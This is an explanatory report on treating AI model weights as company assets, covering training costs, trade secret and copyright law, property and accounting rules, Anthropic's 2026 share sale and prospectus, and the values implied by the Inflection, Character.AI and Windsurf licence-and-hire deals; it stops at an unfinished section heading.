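# Model weights as company assets: effects on security and accountability

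## What model weights are and what it means to own them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, contains billions of them, and together they determine what the model produces in response to an input. Developers store the weights in files, and anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model, even without permission from the company that trained it. These files are now among the most valuable things that technology companies hold, and accountants, lenders and judges have had to work out how to classify them.

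### From training run to file

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called nodes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between those nodes. In training, the model makes a prediction about a piece of data, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a very large number of these steps, the developer saves the weights in a file. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains a line of such a file in ordinary words: matrix number 5 in layer 3 should contain the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on.

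Weights differ from the training data, which are the texts and images the algorithm learned from. A developer could delete all of that data and the model would still run. Weights also differ from source code, which programmers write and can read. The Wolters Kluwer blog post *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* distinguishes the "run file", a classic piece of software, from the much larger file of weights, which raises the legal puzzles. Chips do the arithmetic during training and when the model runs, so a thief with a copy of the weights still needs hardware, though far less than training took.

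Chip time is also where much of the money goes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, use a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The chip they assume has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If it achieves a quarter of that and rents for $2 an hour, both within their ranges, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. That order of magnitude is realistic. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive single run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

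The final training run is the smaller part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of the research computing budget, with wide margins of error. Budgets have since grown a great deal. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, for all purposes, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

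Making a second copy requires none of this. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. At four bytes each, they take up about 700 gigabytes, according to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems*. They fit on one consumer hard drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer them in under ten minutes. A file ten times the size would take about an hour and a half. Whoever copies the file also benefits from all the experiments that led up to it, so the copy is worth more than the final training run cost.

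### Five senses of "asset"

People who call weights an asset may mean different things. To an accountant, an asset is a resource that a company controls and expects to benefit from. Weights have no physical form, so they would be an intangible asset, and accounting rules determine whether the company may record their cost on the balance sheet or must expense it immediately. A property lawyer asks whether the company has a right in the weights that binds everyone, including people who have no contract with it. A lender asks whether the weights can serve as collateral, which is property that the lender may take or sell if the borrower defaults.

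"Asset" has a fourth sense in bankruptcy. When a company fails, its property and rights form a bankruptcy estate, from which its creditors recover what they can, and weights may or may not belong to that estate. Investors use the word most loosely, counting a model as an asset if the company's shares would be worth less without it.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose a start-up sells an assistant for lawyers that runs on another company's model, which it accesses over the internet through a programming interface (API). Investors may value the start-up highly, almost entirely for what that model can do. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues describe what happens when such a firm fails. American bankruptcy law gives the estate only the rights the company had, and this company had a contract for access, not the weights. Its creditors therefore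 cannot claim the model, even though the share value came from it. If the contract forbids transfer, the estate may be unable to sell even the access without the vendor's consent.

Possessing the file does not establish ownership either. Chafetz and colleagues also consider a firm that has adapted a licensed model on its own data. The firm has the adapted weights on its servers, but the licences for the original model and for the data may still prevent it from selling them.

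### Secrets, contracts and copyright

No single legal right covers an AI system. In American law, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), copyright protects the code, patents protect eligible systems and methods, and trade secret law protects weights and datasets.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Mayer Brown's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* recommends relying on trade secrets, supported by contracts, for the near term, partly because they need no approval from a government office. Trade secrecy suits a closed model well. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives weights as an example of what secrecy can protect when outsiders see only a system's output. However, the protection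 does not stop a rival from reaching the same result independently, and it ends once the information is public. The legal right also depends on security, because an owner who guards the weights carelessly may fail the "reasonable steps" condition and have no trade secret for a court to enforce.

The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* is more pessimistic about trade secrets and calls contract the last real defence. If so, that defence is weak, because a contract doesn't bind a thief who never agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley add that some American courts will not enforce contract terms against copying that copyright law allows. They also found that, as of 2024, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use, despite obvious test cases. The licences for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, contain terms that would prohibit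 sexual images of people who have not consented. Many users made such images anyway, and the San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, sued website operators over them.

The same weakness appears in distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This copies much of the original model's ability without touching its weights. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Developers' terms commonly forbid distillation, but Henderson and Lemley point out that a competitor breaks no promise if it trains on outputs that a customer has posted online.

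Copyright would be a stronger right because it binds everyone, but it is doubtful that it covers weights, mainly because no human chose the numbers. American copyright requires a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, cited in a practice guide on Mondaq, an appeals court confirmed that a work made solely by AI cannot be copyrighted. The US Copyright Office asks whether a person had "creative control" over a work and actually formed its expressive elements. It compares someone who prompts an AI system to a patron giving instructions to an artist. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training, where developers pick the data and the method, and an automated process then sets billions of values that nobody reviews one by one. They also argue that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and that weights look much more like a method than like expression.

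A reasonable argument for giving weights copyright protection is that courts have long treated verbatim copying of object code, the ones and zeros a computer executes, as infringement, even though people cannot read it. Someone who downloads weights also copies them verbatim. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of any human text. That seems right, but it doesn't fully settle the case of a developer who shaped the training with unusual care. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters amounts to authorship.

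Developers might claim instead that weights are a protected compilation of their training data. In the United States, the selection of that data would have to be somewhat creative, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that gathering whatever is available on the internet is creative enough. The United States also has no separate right in databases. European law does, so the Wolters Kluwer post discusses whether weights might qualify there.

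Outsiders may have better copyright claims than the developer, because models sometimes memorise parts of the works they trained on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if the weights contain a copy of a book in the legal sense, then making the model infringed the author's copyright, and so does each new copy of the model, including a download of openly released weights to a company's server. A developer could in theory make a model memorise text that the developer owns, then claim copyright in the file. Henderson and Lemley think this unlikely, since the developer would be adopting the same argument that authors are using against it.

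### Why information is an awkward kind of property

English law shows the difficulty of treating information as property. In *Oxford v Moss*, decided in 1978, a student obtained the proof of an examination paper to read it. Because he planned to return the paper, prosecutors charged him with stealing the information on it. The court held that confidential information was not property that a person could steal.

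In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a firm that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to hand over the data until the publisher paid its fees. A garage may keep a car until the owner pays, but the Court of Appeal denied the firm the same right, because the right depends on possession and nobody can possess an electronic database as a garage possesses a car. Lord Justice Floyd said that the disk is property, and so is any copyright or database right, but that the law had never treated the information itself as property. This distinction applies directly to weights.

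Judges had practical as well as doctrinal reasons for caution. A property right binds people who have never dealt with the owner. If information itself could be property, someone who remembered it or worked it out alone might violate another person's rights. Copyright and patent law avoid this by granting limited rights on stated conditions and for a fixed time.

English law traditionally divides personal property into things in possession, which are physical objects, and things in action, which are rights, such as debts, that a holder enforces through the courts. Cryptocurrency fits neither category, and Parliament responded in December 2025 with the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under its one operative section, falling outside both categories does not by itself disqualify anything, digital or otherwise, from being personal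 property.

Lawyers describe the Act's effect differently. Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026) says the Act creates a third category of property. Hill Dickinson's *Property (Digital Assets) Act 2025* says it neither creates a category nor defines which assets qualify, which fits the wording better. The section removes one objection to treating something as property and leaves the remaining questions to the courts.

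Weights would then have to meet English law's traditional criteria for property. Mishcon de Reya's list includes being identifiable, transferable, reasonably permanent, subject to exclusive control, and rivalrous, meaning that one person's use excludes another's. A bitcoin fits these criteria well, because an owner who has spent it cannot spend it again. A file of weights is identifiable and transferable, and it can last as long as its owner wants. But its owner has exclusive control only while the weights stay secret, and the file is not rivalrous, so the Act probably helps AI developers less than it helps cryptocurrency holders.

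### One more holder each time

Economists call a good non-rival when many people can use it at once without leaving less for each other. Model weights are non-rival, so theft, foreclosure or sale can add a new holder without removing the old one. Someone who steals weights by copying them leaves the owner's copy in place, and the owner may not notice the theft. A lender that forecloses on weights receives a copy, while the borrower's own copies remain on backup drives and rented servers until somebody deletes them. A seller can also keep a copy of what it has sold. Contracts and court orders can require deletion, but it is hard to prove that no copy survives.

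In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices against unofficial copies of its Llama model. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

Ownership might limit proliferation, the spread of capable models to holders whom neither the developer nor a government can restrain. Weights command a high price only while few people have them, so an owner loses money when they leak and has a reason to pay for security. But the owner's loss may be much smaller than the harm to the public. If a model leaks when its developer is about to replace it, the company may lose very little, even though a criminal can do as much harm with it as if it had leaked earlier.

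It is also uncertain whether ownership makes companies easier or harder to hold to account for their models. People can sue an owner, and a regulator can order an owner to delete a model. But a company must limit disclosure of its weights to keep them a trade secret, which gives it a continuing reason to refuse outside inspection. Companies can also use their terms of use against critics. While researchers were testing whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted material, the company warned in its terms that it would "come find" users whose infringement cost it money. Midjourney dropped the wording after researchers objected that it deterred their work.

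## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and how accounts treat a trained model

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. To do so, it had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's business, accounts and risks to investors. The sale put a market price on a company whose main products are trained models, but accounting rules allow a developer to record little of that price in its accounts.

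### The share sale

In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later it settled on 980 million shares at $83, and the banks managing the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of about $93.5 billion before fees. About $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares at the same price.

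CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a lower total, $81.3 billion, because it leaves out the underwriters' option. That still beat the previous record, the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion. The shares rose 17% on the first day of trading, to just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

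These prices cover the whole company, including its staff, customers, computing contracts and future models. Valuers have to use other methods to estimate what Claude's weights would sell for on their own.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, or about 55% of revenue. The article does not separate training from the cost of running models for customers, or report whether Anthropic capitalised any training costs, that is, recorded them as an asset to be written down over several years. Under American rules, a developer would normally expense training costs immediately. If Anthropic did so, Claude's weights appear on its balance sheet at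 zero.

A rough calculation limits how far wrong that could be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. Suppose that this was cash from operations, and that operations had broken even in all earlier years. Then the most that Anthropic could have spent from these funds on long-lived assets of every kind is:

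141 + 3.9 − 131 ≈ $14 billion

The true figure is probably lower because operations lost money. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's spending on compute alone was twice its revenue. So even if Anthropic had capitalised some training, the models it paid for in cash could account for at most about 1% of the $1.5 trillion valuation. The calculation excludes anything Anthropic bought with its own shares, such as technology from start-ups it acquired.

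Anthropic's rising value did affect one part of the accounts, where it produced a loss. The company's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Holders can exchange these for shares, so when the shares become more valuable, Anthropic's obligation grows and it must record the increase as an expense. Mowshowitz puts "loss" in quotation marks, since the company did not pay out the money. The accounts recorded this expense but not the models, which were largely why investors valued Anthropic more highly.

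### American rules on research and software

American companies follow the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) maintains. ASC Topic 730 covers research, a planned search for new knowledge, and development, the use of that knowledge to design a new or much improved product. A company must expense the costs of both when it incurs them. When FASB adopted this rule in 1974, it reasoned that many projects fail and that research spending has no dependable link to later income.

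The rule makes an exception for equipment with alternative future uses. A company that buys chips records them as an asset because it could use them for another project. While it trains a model on them, it records their depreciation as research expense. The chips are therefore on the balance sheet, but the weights trained on them usually are not.

Subtopic 350-40 covers software that a company develops for its own use. This includes software that customers reach over the internet without being able to take a copy, which describes most access to Claude. It is debatable whether weights are software at all, but if they are, a developer might look here for permission to capitalise. The traditional version of the rule has three stages:

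1. In the preliminary stage, the company compares possible approaches and expenses the cost.
2. In the application development stage, it writes, installs and tests the software. It capitalises these costs if management has committed the money and will probably complete the project.
3. Once the software is in use, the company expenses maintenance and staff training.

Software for a particular research project falls back under Topic 730, however, and the company then expenses it at every stage.

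In September 2025 FASB issued an amendment, ASU 2025-06, that drops the three stages because programmers now tend to work in short repeated cycles that do not fit them. Under the amendment, a company starts capitalising costs once management has authorised and committed to fund the project and it is probable that the company will complete the software and use it as intended. Completion is not probable while there is significant uncertainty about development, either because the software has novel or unproven features that coding and testing have not yet resolved, or because the company is still substantially revising what the software must do. Companies must apply the amendment in financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, and they may adopt it earlier.

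In the earlier example based on Denain and Wu's formula, a training run costs about $225 million. The experiments that precede the run are research, so the developer expenses them. When the run starts, management has committed the money, and the run will almost certainly produce a file of weights, but nobody knows yet whether the model will have the new abilities that justified the expense. Developers find that out by testing the model during and after training, and by the time they know, they have spent most of the money. On this reading, the developer expenses the whole $225 million under the new rule, as it most likely would under the old one.

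Retraining a proven model on newer documents by the same method is less uncertain. The developer could show that the method works and that it knows what the model must do, so the amendment might well require the developer to capitalise the cost. Oddly, the balance sheet would then include a routine update but not the far more valuable original model.

### The six tests in the international standard

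Listed companies in Britain, the European Union and many other places use international standards instead. Under International Accounting Standard (IAS) 38, a company expenses research costs but must capitalise development costs once it can demonstrate all six conditions in paragraph 57. The table shows how those conditions apply to a new model at the start of its final training run.

| Condition | At the start of the run |
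|---|---|
| It is technically feasible to complete the asset for use or sale | Doubtful for a model with new abilities |
| The company intends to complete it and use or sell it | Usually easy to show |
| The company is able to use or sell it | Likely, unless safety tests, a regulator or a data licence might prevent release |
| The asset will probably generate economic benefits, and the company can explain how | Easier if an earlier model already has paying customers |
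| The company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish | Cash and signed computing contracts are good evidence |
| The company can measure the spending on the asset reliably | Easy for chip-hours, hard for experiments that served several models |

The first condition causes the most trouble. A developer could argue that it met this condition before the run began, because it can use results from small models to predict the large model's error on its training task quite accurately. This argument is reasonable, but a low error doesn't guarantee that the model will be good at the particular work customers pay for. If the developer can't tell the research phase from the development phase, IAS 38 requires it to treat all spending on the project as research.

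Suppose the developer can demonstrate all six conditions only when the run is 80% complete. It has already expensed $180 million, and under paragraph 71 it cannot add that amount back to the cost of the asset. It can capitalise only the remaining $45 million, plus the direct cost of preparing the model for use. If the model has a useful life of 18 months, the $45 million becomes a charge of $2.5 million a month. Even if the model earned billions, its recorded cost would be a fifth of what the final run cost and would include none of the earlier experiments.

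IAS 38 also requires control, meaning the company can obtain the asset's benefits and restrict others' access to them. Legal rights normally provide this control, but employees' legal duty of confidentiality can too. If a developer protects its weights as trade secrets, poor security could therefore weaken both its trade secret claim and its case for counting the weights as an asset. A developer that had published its weights would find it particularly hard to show control.

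IAS 38 allows a company to revalue an intangible asset upwards only if the asset has an active market, in which buyers and sellers regularly trade identical items at public prices. No such market exists for the weights of frontier models, so a company reporting under IAS 38 cannot raise a model's recorded value from cost to market value, however successful the model is.

### The same model after a takeover

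When a company buys another business, the American standard Topic 805 and the international standard IFRS 3 require it to record the identifiable assets it acquires at fair value, roughly the price they would fetch in an orderly sale. This includes assets that the seller never recorded because it built them itself. An intangible asset is identifiable if its owner could separate it from the business and sell or license it, or if it arises from legal or contractual rights. Weights that the seller was free to license would normally qualify.

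Suppose a start-up spent $200 million training a model and recorded the full amount as an expense. A larger company then buys the start-up for $1 billion. Valuers estimate the model at $300 million, the customer contracts at $150 million, and the cash and equipment, less debts, at $100 million. The buyer records these amounts and enters the remaining $450 million as goodwill, the part of the price it cannot assign to anything identifiable. Goodwill includes the value of the employees as a team, because the rules do not allow a buyer to record a workforce as a separate asset.

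The file's recorded value went from zero to $300 million, although the file itself had not changed. Standard-setters defend the difference by arguing that an independent buyer's payment for the business provides evidence of value that in-house development lacks. That evidence is imperfect because the buyer paid for the whole company, and the share assigned to the model is still an estimate. Oddly, the American rules also require a buyer to expense the price of an unfinished model immediately if it was bought without a business and has no alternative future use (Topic 730).

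Balance sheets are therefore a poor way to find out who holds capable models. A company that trained the world's best model and bought a mediocre one might list only the mediocre one as an asset.

### China's rules for data

China's Ministry of Finance has tried to make a related asset, data, more visible in company accounts. Its interim provisions on enterprise data resources took effect on 1 January 2024 and cover data that a company lawfully owns or controls and expects to benefit from. Companies that use such data themselves can record it as an intangible asset, and companies that hold it for sale can record it as inventory. They show the amount on a separate line of the balance sheet.

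Under the provisions, data still has to meet the ordinary accounting standards and is not a new kind of asset. Companies record it at cost, not at the price it might sell for. The provisions apply only to the future, so a company could not capitalise data costs that it had already expensed. Paragraph 71 of IAS 38 contains a similar prohibition.

Few listed companies have used the new line. In annual reports for 2024, roughly 100 of the more than 5,000 companies listed on the mainland recorded any data resources, worth a few billion yuan in total. Several companies that reported data resources in the first quarter of 2024 soon corrected their accounts and removed them, which suggests some early confusion.

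Banks have lent to companies on the basis of their data, and the first of these loans came before the accounting rules. In March 2023, the Shenzhen branch of China Everbright Bank approved a credit line of 10 million yuan for Weiyan Technology, which had listed a data product on the Shenzhen Data Exchange. The bank treated the product as evidence that Weiyan could repay and did not take the data as collateral. A lender can therefore consider data whether or not it is on the borrower's balance sheet, and a balance-sheet entry does not by itself give the lender anything it could sell.

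The provisions cover data but not models trained on it. A Chinese developer must apply the general standard on intangible assets to its models. Like IAS 38, that standard allows it to capitalise development costs on certain conditions. Some companies do this extensively. iFlytek, for example, which develops speech technology and language models, has capitalised a large part of its development spending for years. Two developers with equally good models can report very different profits because one follows American rules and the other Chinese ones.

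The Chinese rules require a company to disclose the carrying amount (the value in its accounts) of any intangible data resources it has pledged as security for a debt. A similar rule for weights would be useful because outsiders could see which models a lender might one day claim.

### Whether unrecorded models escape scrutiny

A model missing from the balance sheet partly escapes inspection. Auditors check accounts for material errors, and they often attend the count of a company's physical stock. They have no similar reason to ask how many copies of a model's weights exist, where they are or who can access them if the weights are recorded at zero. If a thief copies the file, the company has no carrying amount to write down.

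But even if the company capitalised the model, a theft might not lead to a write-down. Under American rules, a company that suspects a long-lived asset has lost value first compares the asset's carrying amount with the future cash it expects the asset, or its asset group, to generate. Suppose the $225 million run were on the books in full and the company expected $2 billion from the model before the theft. If the theft cut that estimate to $1 billion, the company would write down nothing, because $1 billion still exceeds $225 million. Accounts measure whether the owner can recover its costs, and a non-rival asset can keep earning for its owner after a criminal or a foreign government has obtained a copy.

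Securities law is more useful here because it applies whether or not the model is recorded as an asset. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a prospectus to describe the material risks of an investment, and information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Listed companies must also describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, they must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule's definition of an incident includes unauthorised access that jeopardises the confidentiality of information, so it can cover the copying of weights even if the original file is undamaged.

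Anthropic's prospectus did discuss the theft of weights. Hetzscholdt's *Anthropic S-1* (2026) includes an analysis by ChatGPT-6, which cites the prospectus on a delay of more than a month in training a frontier model, during which the company strengthened its protection against such theft. Investors could not have learned this from the balance sheet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) also reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, about half of which Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030. A company generally records a purchase as a liability only when the supplier delivers, so investors find such commitments in notes and risk descriptions.

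These duties have gaps. The four-day clock starts only when the company decides that an incident is material, although it must decide without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone the report if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, as it plausibly could after the theft of a frontier model. The test is whether the incident matters to investors, not to the public, so a company might reasonably decide that it need not report the theft of a model it was about to retire.

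A prospectus can list many risks without being candid about them. Mowshowitz complains that in its prospectus Anthropic only briefly mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its future. He thinks the company played down the danger to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Much of any prospectus is also standard wording that lawyers include to protect the company.

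Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 does give shareholders one strong remedy. People who bought shares in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement without proving that the company intended to mislead them. An inaccurate description of its security could by itself expose Anthropic to claims.

Public shareholders have little voting power under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The co-founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust generally elects most of the board. Public shareholders who learn something alarming can sell their shares or sue, but they can't replace the management. A developer that stays private and has few shareholders doesn't have to give the public the prospectus or the incident reports, however valuable its weights are.

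### The case for and against capitalising

The best accounting argument for capitalising models is that a model's costs come before the income it earns. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold each year, from $433 million in 2023. With growth like that, this year's income comes from last year's cheaper model, while this year's expenses include the more expensive model that will replace it.

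Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model in one year. The next year, the model earns $2 billion after running costs, and the developer spends $4 billion training its successor. If the developer expenses training, it reports a $2 billion loss in the second year. If it capitalises training and writes each model off over the year in which it earns money, it reports a $1 billion profit, although its cash flow is the same. The profit figure is more useful to an investor judging whether models pay for themselves, and the loss figure to one judging whether the company will need more money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in that quarter on revenue of $17 billion. Without knowing how much Anthropic spent on training future models, investors cannot easily tell from that loss whether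 the models already on sale are paying for themselves.

Research on other industries gives capitalisation some support. In 1996, Baruch Lev and Theodore Sougiannis estimated what American companies' accounts would look like if research and development were recorded as an asset, and found that the adjusted figures were relevant to investors. Capitalisation would also make the accounts of companies that build models easier to compare with those of companies that buy them. An auditor would need a list of capitalised models, with the cost and useful life of each, which outsiders do not normally have now.

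But capitalising gives managers more room to flatter their results. WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, disclosed in 2002 that it had improperly treated $3.8 billion of ordinary operating costs as assets, which turned losses into apparent profits. AI developers would have to make much harder judgements than WorldCom did, such as when an experiment became development and whether a model will last nine months or three years. The resulting figure would still be a cost, which is a bad guide to the value of weights because an expensive training run can produce a model that nobody wants, and competitors could be willing to pay billions for one that was cheap to train.

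Capitalising could also affect safety. Suppose a company has capitalised the $225 million model with a useful life of 18 months and finds after six months that the model is dangerous. Withdrawing it would force the company to write off the remaining $150 million at once. The money is already spent, so the write-off should not affect the decision, but it may sway managers with profit targets. A developer that expensed the training at the start would lose future sales but face no write-off. Current rules therefore make it slightly easier to retire a model, though that was not their purpose.

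Companies could provide most of the useful information without changing the balance sheet. In a note to the accounts, they could report the year's spending on final training runs and on experiments, list the main models in service, and say which of these they have pledged to lenders. Regulators and investors would then know what the company had to protect, though not whether the weights were secure.

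## Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf: what a trained model sells for

Trained models are rarely sold separately, so they have no published prices. The closest evidence comes from licence-and-hire deals, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the start-up. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI the same year and another with Windsurf in 2025. The sums ranged from about $650 million to $2.7 billion, but probably only a small part was for the weights.

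### The three deals

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. The company trained its own language models and used them in Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a friendly companion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all of their staff, and signed several contracts with Inflection. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority later reviewed the arrangement. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, a waiver of legal claims over the hiring, a larger line of credit and a promise of temporary engineering help. Inflection kept ownership of its models and could license them to others.

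The CMA removed the prices from its published decision, so the figures come from the press. *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*, by Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes, reported the $650 million total. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* reported that $620 million was for the licence and around $30 million for the waiver.

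Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to AI characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google, and *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reported their return in August 2024. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2024), disclosed that it paid $2.7 billion in cash and cancelled convertible instruments it held in the start-up. In exchange, it received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's then-current language model technology. Some researchers moved with the founders, but most staff stayed, and the company's top lawyer became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*.

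Windsurf made a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. It had begun to train its own models but relied heavily on other companies' models. OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, but the purchase fell through. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* traces this partly to Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, which would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. In July 2025 Google made a deal with Windsurf for about $2.4 billion, as Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reported, and took no shares in the company.

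Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff, according to Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition*. Most of the 250 employees stayed. Three days later Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought the rest of the company, including its editor, brand, customer contracts and remaining intellectual property.

### Three ways to value a model

Valuers have three standard methods for an asset without a market price. Under the cost method, they estimate what a competent developer would spend today to build an equivalent. A buyer that already knew the right data and settings could repeat the $225 million training run from the earlier example for about that sum. A buyer that also had to repeat the research might need $2.25 billion, if the final run was a tenth of the total, as Denain and Wu estimate it was at OpenAI in 2024. The method therefore gives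 a tenfold range for the same file. The estimate also falls over time as chips and training methods improve, and it may fall close to zero if a developer releases a comparable open-weight model, which anyone may download.

Under the market method, valuers look at the prices of similar assets. This works well for houses because many are sold and the price covers only the property. The few model deals on record included staff as well as a licence. The licences were non-exclusive, so even a separate price for one would be for a copy of the model rather than sole ownership.

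The income method starts from what the model will earn. One common version uses a royalty. A company that owns its model avoids paying someone else to license one, and the valuer treats this saving as the model's income. Future savings are worth less than money today, so the valuer discounts them at the annual return an investor would demand for the risk:

value = sum over each year *t* of (revenue × royalty rate) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^*t*

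Suppose a model earns $4 billion in revenue in its first year, $1 billion in its second, and nothing after that. The royalty rate is 25% and the discount rate is 20%.

| Year | Revenue | Royalty | Divided by | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 billion | $1 billion | 1.20 | $0.83 billion |
| 2 | $1 billion | $0.25 billion | 1.44 | $0.17 billion |
| Total | | | | about $1.0 billion |

If the same model earned $4 billion a year for five years, it would be worth about $3.0 billion. The discount rate matters much less for a short-lived model. Raising it from 20% to 30% lowers the two-year value by only 9%, to $0.92 billion. Halving the royalty rate halves the value, and valuers have few real licences to base the rate on. But a valuer who misjudges the model's useful life, the period over which it earns money, can get the value wrong by a factor of three even with the right royalty rate.

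The value also falls quickly as the model ages. After one year, the two-year model is worth $0.21 billion to its owner, about a fifth of its original value.

### How long a model earns money

Some models are withdrawn within months. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API that July because a newer model did similar work at much lower cost. GPT-4, however, stayed available in ChatGPT for about two years, even after OpenAI had added better models. Some business customers also keep using an old model because they have built and tested their software around it.

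Open-weight models also limit a trained model's useful life. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Distillation helps rivals catch up. Free substitutes can displace a company's own older models, as they did at Character.AI. After its founders left, the company stopped developing its own models and turned to open ones from Meta, DeepSeek and others, according to Sacra's *Character.AI pivots from models to product*.

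Still, a rival that matches a model's test scores does not immediately take its customers. Anthropic earned billions each quarter in 2026, although strong open-weight models had been available for well over a year. Customers may pay for reliability, support and slightly better quality. It seems safest to assume that a developer begins to lose pricing power after the three-month gap, but that its revenue lasts longer.

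Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that investors should judge each model as if it were a separate company. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes Amodei's example. A model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 brings in $200 million in 2024, and each successor costs ten times as much as the last. One model's income arrives while the company is paying to train the next, as in the earlier argument for capitalising training costs. The company's annual loss grows to $8 billion by the third year, even though each finished model has earned twice its cost.

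The arithmetic is right, but whether the first model made a profit depends on what the $100 million includes. If it covers only the final training run, and research cost nine times as much, the model lost a lot of money. Amodei acknowledges that running the model also costs money and thinks this does not change the basic picture, but if running costs took half of the revenue, the model would only just repay its training.

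Dubach adds that the example depends on customers continuing to pay a premium. Suppose the $200 million would have arrived evenly over the year, but an open-weight model of equal quality ended sales after six months. The developer would have received $100 million, enough to cover training but not the cost of running the model. Amodei also considers the possibility that models stop improving, which could leave a company with one very expensive model that never earns back its cost. His method is still a better guide to past models than the company's total loss, but it cannot show whether the newest and most expensive model will follow the pattern.

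### What else the buyers paid for

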